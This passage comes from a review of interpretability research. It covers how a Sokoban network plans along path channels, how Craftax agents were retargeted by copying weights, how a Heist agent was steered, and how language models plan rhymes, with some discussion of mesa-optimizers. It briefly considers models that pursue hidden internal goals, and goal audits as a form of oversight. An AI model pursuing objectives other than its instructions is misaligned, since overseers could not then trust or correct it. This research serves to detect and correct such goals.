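- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

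In both cases the answer can also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. *Model-Free Planning*, Bush's summary of the work, reports F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and reach 1 for a perfect probe. The scores were above 0.8 for the agent's movements and above 0.86 for the boxes'. The same kind of probe scored only 0.2 and 0.25 when it used the picture instead, so the network had already computed most of this information.

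The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop tick by tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, which resembles bidirectional search. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, but the box would have blocked the corridor and the agent couldn't have got behind it to finish pushing it. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked.

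The network can also form plans for six boxes and six targets, although it was trained only on levels with four of each. When Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, its plans became steadily more accurate over those ticks. This fits iterative planning better than memorised solutions.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of agents the trained network and the research question but withheld the results. The agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings on average. They were better at finding probes than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the bidirectional planning.

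Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short solution, which the network normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. For example, the first edit steers the network away from pushing a box through a doorway, and the second steers it towards pushing the box the other way round the wall.

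With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels that tested its own path, and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of levels that tested a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. An edit counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level, so in every success the boxes still ended up on the targets.

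### Directions written on the board

A probe shows that a plan is present, but not how the network builds it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network and the weights that connect them. They reported the work in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels, which they call path channels, hold the plan in a readable form. A "box right" channel, for instance, is active at a square if the agent is going to push a box right from there. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares, each with an active direction that leads to the next. They tested the channels' labels by changing activations to make the agent choose a different move.

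| Group | Channels | What the channels hold | Cases where an edit changed the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together | Not reported |
| Next move | 8 | The agent's next move | 98.9% and 99.7% for two subgroups |
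| Entities | 8 | Mainly target squares, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | Not reported |

Editing the box and agent channels together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases, where a case counted as a success if the edit could move the agent in any one of the alternative directions. The 2024 study's box probe succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases under the same scoring, but in 49.3 per cent when the study averaged over the alternative directions. Editing these channels to produce one particular move would therefore probably succeed in fewer than 88.1 per cent of cases.

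The network also has short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box has to go right from a square, and later another box has to go down from the same square. The long-term "box down" channel holds the second move until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels the network relies on for memory by replacing the contents of some channels with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels and 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels. These reductions are relative, so a network that normally solves 76.6 per cent of medium levels would still solve about 32 per cent without the path channels'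 memory and about 69 per cent without the other channels' memory.

### How a route grows, fails and wins

A row of seven squares in an open room shows a simplified version of the mechanism. A box is on square 4, and the target is square 7.

1. The network's encoder, the part that reads the picture, activates "box right" at square 4, where the box is. It also activates "box right" at square 6, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.
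2. The kernels, the small grids of weights that each convolutional layer applies at every square, extend both ends. A box that leaves square 4 to the right arrives at square 5, so "box right" becomes active there. The backward extension from square 6 reaches square 5 as well.
3. The route from 4 to 7 is complete. Negative contributions at the target stop it from growing any further.

If the target is square 1 instead, the encoder activates "box left" at squares 4 and 2, and the same kind of kernels fill in square 3. The network therefore learned something like the heuristic |n − t| rather than 7 − n. It had to, because the target positions varied between training levels.

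One set of kernels extends a route in a straight line and a weaker set makes it turn, so a route usually goes straight until something stops it. Walls stop a route in much the same way as targets do, by contributing negatively to the path channels.

These negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. In a 20 by 20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a route grow backward from the target. At a fork it continued straight up, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. The activation at the second wall became strongly negative. The extension kernels carried this negative value back along the route, as they would a positive one, until the straight branch at the fork weakened. The other branch then grew and joined the route coming from the box.

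When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. Similar edits across 512 levels stopped the network from pruning the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The lower figure for short-term channels is partly expected, because negative values there have other uses too.

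One of those uses is choosing between routes. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are active at first. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reduce one another's activations, so a slightly stronger activation for "down" soon eliminates "right". When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between those two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

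An activation in a path channel is therefore both part of the plan and a score for that part. The researchers compare these scores to a value function. In most of the planners described earlier, the plan and its estimated value are separate data, so an editor could change one without the other. In this network, raising a route's estimated value also strengthens that route in the plan.

This account covers much, but not all, of the network. The extension pattern is clearest when the researchers average many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they display don't show it. They can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by a single square changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

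However, four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main structure of path channels and extension kernels. In the original network, the competition between directions appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes like Bush's to four larger recurrent Sokoban networks. A network with fewer layers did less planning in each update but caught up by continuing to plan over later steps.

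### Making the planner reach further

Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to improve the network on levels much larger than those it trained on. The network could solve the 20 by 20 level with the fork, but not the same level enlarged to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. The activations faded as a route grew longer, and the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. Routes then kept their strength for longer, and the network solved the 40 by 40 version. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the memory weights.

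This edit is unusual because it made the network more competent. It did not change the goal, since the stronger routes still ran from boxes to targets.

### Where the goal is

The network's goal is to have every box on a target. Different parts of the network supply different parts of this goal, and no single place stores all of it.

The encoder reads the targets' positions from the picture and passes them to the path channels. Eight entity channels also mark the targets, some of which mark boxes or the agent too. When Taufeeque and colleagues ablated one of these channels, the network's behaviour changed in 18 of 20 levels. But that channel carries information about targets, boxes and the agent, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the target information changes.

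The network's weights determine how it responds to a target. Routes lead to targets because the encoder's kernels start routes there and other weights stop them there. If those kernels started routes at some other feature of the picture, the rest of the network would presumably extend them just as readily. This is a procedural goal, like the one in Soar's block-stacking program, but it is spread over many kernels in several layers instead of being contained in one readable rule.

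The preference for short routes is even harder to locate. The training reward took off 0.1 for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of route length in the path channels' values. They tested this with a level that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each missing its last two squares, and let the network continue. It completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one.

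So the network favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. This is usually the shorter one, because routes grow at a limited speed. To make the agent take longer routes, an editor would have to change how routes grow, because the network has no number for a penalty per step.

The network does have a separate output that the training algorithm used to estimate future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. As in Leela, reversing the estimate would not change the network's moves.

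### What the published edits changed

All the successful edits changed the network's plan. Bush and colleagues made the network push boxes to the same set of targets by a longer route, and the edits to the path channels changed its next move. In the warehouse example, these would be edits to the robot's path.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also reports that when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. The edits to boxes also tended to fail if they would have left a box stuck against a wall, unable to reach its target. In both cases the original goal was still shaping the network's choices.

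In the same study, the researchers also tried to change something more like a goal, the next target the agent would fill, using a probe trained to identify it. This worked in 4.6 per cent of cases on average and in 13.2 per cent by the more generous scoring. The probe wasn't very accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.54, so the network may not represent its next target in the form the probe assumed. Each target is a subgoal, so even a successful edit would only have changed the order in which the agent filled its targets, or which box went where. The agent would still have had to fill all four.

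### Writing in a new target

A better test would be to write a target into the entity channels at an empty square and erase a real target elsewhere. None of these studies tried this. If the agent then pushed a box to the empty square, that would indicate that the rest of the network gets its targets from the entity channels, and the experiment would resemble the edits to channel 55 in the mouse.

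Judging by the weights, this edit would probably be weak by itself. The encoder feeds the picture into all three layers at every tick and starts routes directly from it, so it would keep starting routes to k whatever the entity channels contained. Since target channels help to stop routes, the edit might only make some routes end at m by mistake and let others run past k.

A complete edit would also have to change what the encoder contributes. This is easier than it sounds, because the encoder is linear apart from a constant. If x is the picture and Δ is the change that moves the target mark from k to m, then

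E(x + Δ) − E(x) = W ∗ Δ

where E is the encoder, W is its combined weights and ∗ means convolution. The right-hand side does not depend on the rest of the picture. An editor could therefore compute this steering vector once and add it to the encoder's output in any level with the same two squares empty. Unlike the cheese vector, it would match a real change in the picture exactly, wherever the agent and the other boxes were. It would also be pointless, since repainting the picture has the same effect.

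The repainted network would almost certainly push a box to m, as it would for a real target. It is harder to say than it was for the mouse whether that counts as a new goal or a false belief. Cheese is an object that is either there or not, while a Sokoban target is ordinary floor marked to show where a box should go. The marks work much like the formula "box at m" in STRIPS, so the picture already serves as a goal input for one kind of goal.

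An experimenter could learn more by removing the edit once the box reached m. The picture would then show a box on plain floor and an empty target at k. If the agent pushed the box from m to k, the edit would have worked like the false belief in the warehouse example. Nobody could run this test on the mouse's network, because it had no memory. In the Sokoban network, a plan or target left in memory could conflict with the corrected picture, and the experimenter could measure how long that plan or target lasted.

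### Aiming at a different kind of outcome

Some new goals need no editing inside the network, because an outsider can express them as target marks. Others would require new machinery.

| New goal | What an editor would probably have to change |
|---|---|
| Boxes on four chosen squares | Only the target marks in the picture |
| One particular box on one particular target | The routes themselves, because the marks do not say which box belongs where |
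| The agent on a chosen square, with the boxes left alone | The weights that start routes, so that one begins in the agent channels at that square and none begin at the boxes |
| The boxes as far apart as possible | A new way of comparing whole arrangements of boxes |

The third goal could reuse much of the existing network. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which normally find the agent's path to a box and might also find its path to an empty square. This is close to the rewiring in Wentworth's proposal. The editor would have to change the starting weights in every layer that has its own copy of the plan and keep the old ones from interfering.

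The fourth goal is much harder because the network has no single description of the board as it would be after a plan is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it handles each box separately. STRIPS and AlphaZero can compute the position after a sequence of moves and then apply a new test to it. The Sokoban network has rules for continuing a route from one square to the next, but nobody has found a complete predicted position inside it that an editor could score differently.

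The network's learned shortcuts could also cause trouble under a new goal. It avoids certain pushes that would trap a box away from its target, but an agent with a goal unrelated to targets might need some of those pushes. A planner that reuses old dead ends has the same problem, as in the example with the drop between squares 2 and 1.

In *Searching for Goals*, an essay about trying to redirect a different agent, Bush notes that the Sokoban agent does long-range planning but that its environment makes retargeting infeasible. Bush doesn't argue this in detail, but the agent's training supports it. Every level required the same outcome, so the network never had to choose between kinds of goal or keep track of which one was current. Experimenters also have few natural alternatives to test, since a Sokoban level contains little except boxes, walls and targets.

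### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether agents of this kind exist. They present it as a mesa-optimizer, with a search and a goal of its own, and cite its planning process and learned value function as evidence. In their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they are slightly more cautious and call the value function "sort of a value function".

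The team's view has changed. In 2024, *Pacing outside the box* called the network a mesa-optimizer because of its behaviour. But the paper from the same year concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The researchers had failed to find a value for each plan with a probe, and had found no relation between the benefit of extra thinking time and the number of states that A* had to examine. The later analysis found the values in the path channels, as part of the plan itself.

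That analysis is good evidence that the network searches. It starts several routes, extends them according to how boxes move, drops those that hit obstacles and keeps a winner. Changing the relevant activations and weights caused the predicted failures. Memorised responses alone would be a poor explanation for these findings, or for how the network solved the 40 by 40 level.

The case for an internal objective is weaker. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* quotes the original description of such a network, which searches through possible plans "according to some objective function". The usual definition of an optimizer also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. In the Sokoban network, a high value mostly means that a route has connected to a target and nothing has blocked it. The value does not measure how good the final arrangement is, and the experiment with the 13-square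 route shows that it can favour the worse of two successful plans. The requirement that boxes end up on targets comes from the weights that start and stop the routes.

Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on how strictly one reads "objective". It is one if a procedural goal is enough, but nobody has shown that it has an objective in the stricter sense of a separate component that scores outcomes. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that current networks use heuristics that approximate parts of an optimization process less cleanly than a hand-written tree search, and the Sokoban network fits that description well.

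We also can't infer much from the label about whether an outsider can replace the goal. An earlier experiment in the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, found a network that solves mazes by marking every dead end, leaving only the route between two given squares. The essay calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two squares, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network can handle a harder task, but it is limited in the same way, because it accepts new places for the boxes and has no known input for any other kind of goal.

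Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work on language-model agents could allow people to find, audit and correct their goals. They have made considerable progress on finding the goal in this small network, and identifying the difference between the step penalty and the learned preference for quick connections is a modest example of an audit. Correcting a goal would require a further experiment, such as rewiring the kernels that start routes so they respond to something other than a target.

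## A Craftax agent in which no goal representation was found

Thomas Bush, who led the probing experiments on a Sokoban network, also tried to retarget an agent that plays Craftax, a game with dozens of goals. Bush describes the attempt in *Searching for Goals*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The attempt directly tested Wentworth's proposal. Bush found no representation of the agent's current goal, so the first half of the test failed. But Bush could change what the agent pursued by copying a small number of weights into it from a retrained version.

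### A game with many goals

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, crafts tools and fights creatures, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a world with nine floors, newly generated for each episode, and 65 achievements. An achievement earns points only the first time the player completes it in an episode, and harder ones are worth more. One of the game's designers needed about five hours to complete every achievement in a single run.

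At each step the agent receives 8,268 numbers describing the blocks and creatures in view, its inventory and its health, and it chooses one of 43 actions. Bush's agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that can look back at stored earlier observations. It has no built-in world model or search. Bush trained it for a billion steps, equivalent to more than six years of continuous human play. Bush used the training recipe from Gautier's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024). Gautier's agent reached the third floor, further than any method the game's designers had tested.

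Bush expected Craftax to encourage a kind of reasoning that an outsider could redirect to different goals. The game has no single end goal, so the agent has to keep moving from one task to another. Many tasks also have prerequisites. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Many of these tasks use the same skills, such as navigation and combat. A single routine with a slot for the current goal could then serve for wood, coal and water, as in Wentworth's argument from subproblems.

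There is also reason to doubt that training would produce such a slot, because the reward scheme never changes and nobody tells the agent to fetch coal now and wood later. If the agent is beside a crafting table with wood and no pickaxe, a learned reaction to that situation is enough to make it craft one. Crafting changes its inventory, which can trigger the next reaction. A long chain of such reactions could get the agent through many prerequisites without any stored goal.

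### What the probes found

Bush trained linear probes to predict four things from the agent's activations:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view it would interact with

The probes were accurate, but probes Bush trained to predict the same things from the raw observation did about as well.

This comparison matters because the network computes its activations from the observation, so the activations will still contain much of the same information. In the crafting-table example, a probe that predicts "pickaxe next" may only be detecting the wood, the table and the missing pickaxe. It would then predict well even if the network had no representation of what it was about to do. If the network had computed a goal and stored it, a probe should predict the agent's behaviour better from the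 activations than from the input. In the Sokoban network, predictions from the activations were much better than predictions from the input.

Experiments with Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends, show how much an agent can learn from its inventory. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed parts of the observation and measured how an agent's estimate of future reward changed. They swapped the inventories of early-game and late-game scenes. In 89.1 per cent of pairs, the late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes, as expected if the agent uses its inventory to judge how many rewards are left. They also varied whether a diamond was in view and whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. In 95.61 per cent of cases, the estimate was highest when both were present.

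This agent had no memory, so it had to estimate its progress from the current observation alone. As in Leela, this estimate is separate from the choice of action, so the result doesn't show how the agent picks its next task. But it does show that an agent can determine from the current observation which rewards it can still collect, without carrying a goal from one step to the next.

Bush also used the probes' vectors as steering vectors, but they did not make the agent pursue other goals. One would expect this if the probes had mostly picked up features of the scene.

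Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, but the evidence shows only that linear probes found no extra information about these four candidates. The network could represent its goals in a form that a linear probe can't read, or its goals could be ones that the probes didn't test for, such as "explore to the north". The baseline's high accuracy also leaves little room for improvement. A stored goal would be most informative when the agent has a real choice, for instance with coal on one side and iron on the other. If such moments are rare, an average over all steps could hide any improvement at those moments.

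### Copying weights from a retrained agent

Bush's second attempt was to look for goals in the weights. The idea came from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Copying about 0.01 per cent of the fine-tuned model's weights into the original model was enough to recover at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance.

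Bush adapted this to Craftax as follows:

1. Replace the game's reward with a new one, such as a reward only for killing cows, and train the agent for another 50 million steps. During this training, penalise the total size of the changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave the rest alone.
4. Run this agent for 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

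In symbols, the edited agent has the weights

θ = θ_old + m ⊙ (θ_tuned − θ_old)

where m contains a 1 for each copied weight and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Bush did this for twelve rewards:

| The agent earns reward only for | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four separate rewards) | No strict prerequisites, though weapons help |
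| Making torches or arrows (two) | Bringing materials to a crafting table |
| Gathering wood, stone, coal or iron (four) | A pickaxe, except for wood |
| Placing stone on water or on lava (two) | Gathering stone and finding water or lava |

Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned one.

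Bush's result shows that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the agent's original goals were ever stored in so few weights. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the most-changed weights were a poor guide to where a skill was located, and used a further optimisation step to choose better ones. They also found that with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, no small set of weights worked unless they penalised changes to the weights. Bush also penalised such changes, which may have concentrated the new behaviour in a few weights.

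Bush also measured only the new reward. An agent that kills as many cows as the fine-tuned one might still spend the rest of its time on its old achievements, so the results don't show how much of the original goal remains.

### Overlap between goals and between runs

The sets of copied weights did have some structure. For each pair of rewards, Bush compared the two sets of 25,000 most-changed weights. Two random sets of that size would share about 125 weights. Many pairs shared far more, and the pattern made sense. For instance, the sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped heavily, and both tasks require exploration, survival and combat. This suggests that some of the overlap reflects shared skills rather than shared goals.

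Bush then repeated the fine-tuning for each reward five times in different randomly generated worlds. A substantial share of the weights that changed most were the same in all five runs, although almost no overlap would be expected by chance. Bush takes this as evidence that at least some of these weights correspond to the task.

Chance is a weak standard, though, because some weights may change easily whatever the reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared two training runs that started from the same language model but used different data, a different random seed and a different algorithm. Of the weights that one run changed, 59.1 per cent also changed in the other, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. Better evidence linking weights to a goal would be that repeated runs on the same reward overlap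 much more than runs on different rewards. Bush measured overlap across five runs at once for the same reward but in pairs for different rewards, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Finally, Bush copied in the weights for two rewards together, averaging any that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals. Bush measured how much of the improvement on one goal remained when the second was added. For example, if the cow weights alone led to ten extra kills per episode, and the cow and torch weights together led to eight, the agent would have kept 80 per cent of the improvement.

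McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of a language model on easier and harder versions of a set of tasks. The weights that training changed in each copy overlapped by 65 per cent, but the directions of the changes were almost unrelated. Merging the copies worked as well as training one model on both versions, which the overlap alone would not have predicted. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that every merging method tested on a pair of language models trained by reinforcement learning made performance worse.

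### Twelve goals without a slot

Bush's method needs a new reward, 50 million more steps of play and a new set of weights for every goal. The weights for killing cows can't be adjusted to mean "torches" or "iron", and nobody can write down the weights for a goal the agent hasn't trained on. A route planner with a goal slot, by contrast, needs no new training to plan a route to a new city.

Fine-tuning may also have only strengthened one of the agent's existing habits, which is a much simpler change than replacing a goal. Suppose the agent sees a tree and a cow, and its learned reactions give approaching the tree a score of 2 and approaching the cow a score of 1. If fine-tuning raises the cow's score to 3, the agent will hunt cows instead. Bush thinks this is the most likely explanation, and describes the agent as having goal-specific reflexes that outsiders can partly retarget, without any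 long-term reasoning towards a goal. The successful combination of two goals fits this account, because two habits can be strong at once, whereas entering a second city as the destination in a navigation system replaces the first.

The choice of rewards makes it hard to rule this out. Ten of the twelve rewards were for things that already earned the agent points once per episode, and placing stone on water or lava helps it get around. A harder test would reward something useless in the normal game, or change the recipe for torches after the transplant. An agent that was planning for torches and could see the new recipe should start collecting different materials, while one with a stronger coal habit would keep mining coal.

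A Craftax agent can have a goal slot. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) defined 512 goals in the game, from standing next to a tree to reaching the fifth dungeon level, and trained agents to pursue any one of them on request. Some of their networks take the goal as an input. Another scores every action for all 512 goals at once, and the agent uses the scores for the goal it has been given. This second kind of network made more progress on many hard goals but often did worse on easy ones, probably because it has to divide its capacity among all 512. The best results came from training both kinds together.

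Unlike these agents, Bush's always had the same reward, so it could do well without a goal slot, and apparently it did. Even a slot that was designed in can be limited to certain goals. For example, the network that scores all 512 goals has no output for any other goal.

It is unclear how far Bush's negative result extends to other agents. Bush studied a single, fairly small network and published the work as a blog post, calling it preliminary. Other agents without a built-in planner may reason further ahead. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent networks that forage and avoid predators in a large simulated world, but it does not report any attempt to change their goals.

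### An agent that collects keys in order

A later experiment had more success with activations. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a small convolutional network that plays Heist, a maze game. The agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks that block its way to a gem. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, although the researchers had expected each item to have its own channels, like the cheese channels in the mouse's network.

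They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. Without any change to its activations, it went for the blue key 93 per cent of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent of trials. Steering it to the gem was harder, and the best result, 50 per cent, came from shifting the activations in the first layer.

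The researchers' explanation suggests that this intervention gives the agent something like a false belief about its progress, even though it appears to select a goal. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects things. Raising all of them makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone and the green one is next. On this account, the agent is still following its original order but is mistaken about how far it has got. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain the red key.

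A more targeted edit was more reliable. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth every time. It still avoided the zeroed arms however they rearranged the items. The edit therefore selects a place rather than a kind of object, much like the edits to the mouse's network. The researchers tested one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and steered it only towards items it had already learned to collect.

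## Language models: replacing a planned rhyme, a destination or a robot's task

Bush had to retrain the Craftax agent for every new goal, but anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing it. The text works as a goal input, like the goal pictures that some learned planners accept, but it can describe almost any outcome. It is less clear whether someone could change the goal by editing the network's activations and leaving the text alone. Anyone who suspected that a model was pursuing something other than its instructions would need such an edit.

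Much of the research on this question uses rhyming couplets. The goal is small and easy to check, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first.

### Choosing the word before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can select a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, rather than finding one only when it reaches the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder from the maze transformers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second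 line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, removing the comparison with a starving animal. In this couplet, edits to the planned word worked only when made at the line break.

The researchers also injected words that the model would not otherwise have chosen as line endings. Across 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The "green" feature came from another poem, so the model already had the concept.

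The edit replaced only the final word, which is a subgoal, like Sacramento on the way to Seattle. The model was still supposed to be writing a rhyming couplet, and it failed at that larger task because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

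### Do the words before the rhyme change too?

An edit that changes only the last word is a weak kind of retargeting, because the words before it still lead towards the original target. Two papers from 2026 therefore test for both forward planning, in which earlier activations determine a later word, and backward planning, in which those activations also shape the words in between so that the later word fits.

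Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight". For each pair of groups, they computed a steering vector from the old rhyme to the new one. They then added 1.5 times that vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

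In most of the models, steered couplets had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets had the correct one. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. In steered lines, models restored the new rhyme about as often as they restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines. This is good evidence that steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

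The same method worked on short answers to questions. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from "elephant" towards "whale", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They found this effect in all 23 models.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the old rhyme by −3 and added features for a new rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The edit was fairly effective, since these models rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time without steering.

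Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but the changed words didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model finish the line again with the steering still on. It produced the new rhyme about as often after the steered words as after its original words. With the steering off, it finished the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

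The two tests probably disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place, while Maar and colleagues removed it and measured only what the words in the second line contributed. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still get the old rhyme from the first line once the steering was off, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't show that the words in the second line favoured the old rhyme. With the steering on, the edited first line pushed the model towards the new rhyme whatever came next, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words.

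The difference in measures may not explain all of the disagreement. Steering succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time in the Qwen-3 experiment, so better preparation in the second line could have raised the rate considerably. The edits also differed. Maar and colleagues shifted all the activations at one token in one layer, while Hanna and Ameisen changed features selected by an automatic rule, which they acknowledge misses some relevant features. Both groups studied Qwen-3 models, so model family can't be the whole explanation. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

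The papers agree more closely on when the rhyme starts to matter, which is towards the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 begins that line with little planning. Later, features that signal the approaching end of the line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Maar and colleagues traced the effect of steering in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to two attention heads, which mattered mostly towards the end of the second line. Patching just these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples.

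Some of the planning may therefore cover only a closing phrase. In a few couplets, the largest Qwen-3 model had a feature for one particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models partway through children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the new word, but few of the results were coherent and also both contained the word and prepared for it.

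### A new rhyme, or a false record of the first line?

A third group, Ma and Rui (2026), used activation patching in *Where's the Plan?* to look for the exact position of the information that determines the rhyme. They used pairs of first lines that differ in their last word. In one pair, the lines end in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". If a model given the "fright" line then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had changed the rhyme.

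The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at one position. It includes the smallest and largest models in each family, and the second-largest Gemma model.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
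| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

In most of these models, the rhyme depends on the word that ends the first line, but in the largest Gemma 3 model, that word's influence passes to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Patching a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which together produced 90 per cent of the effect. They used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

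Probes alone would have given the wrong answer. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the next token. But patching the line break had almost no effect in the Qwen3 and Llama models, so they apparently didn't use the copy of the rhyme stored there.

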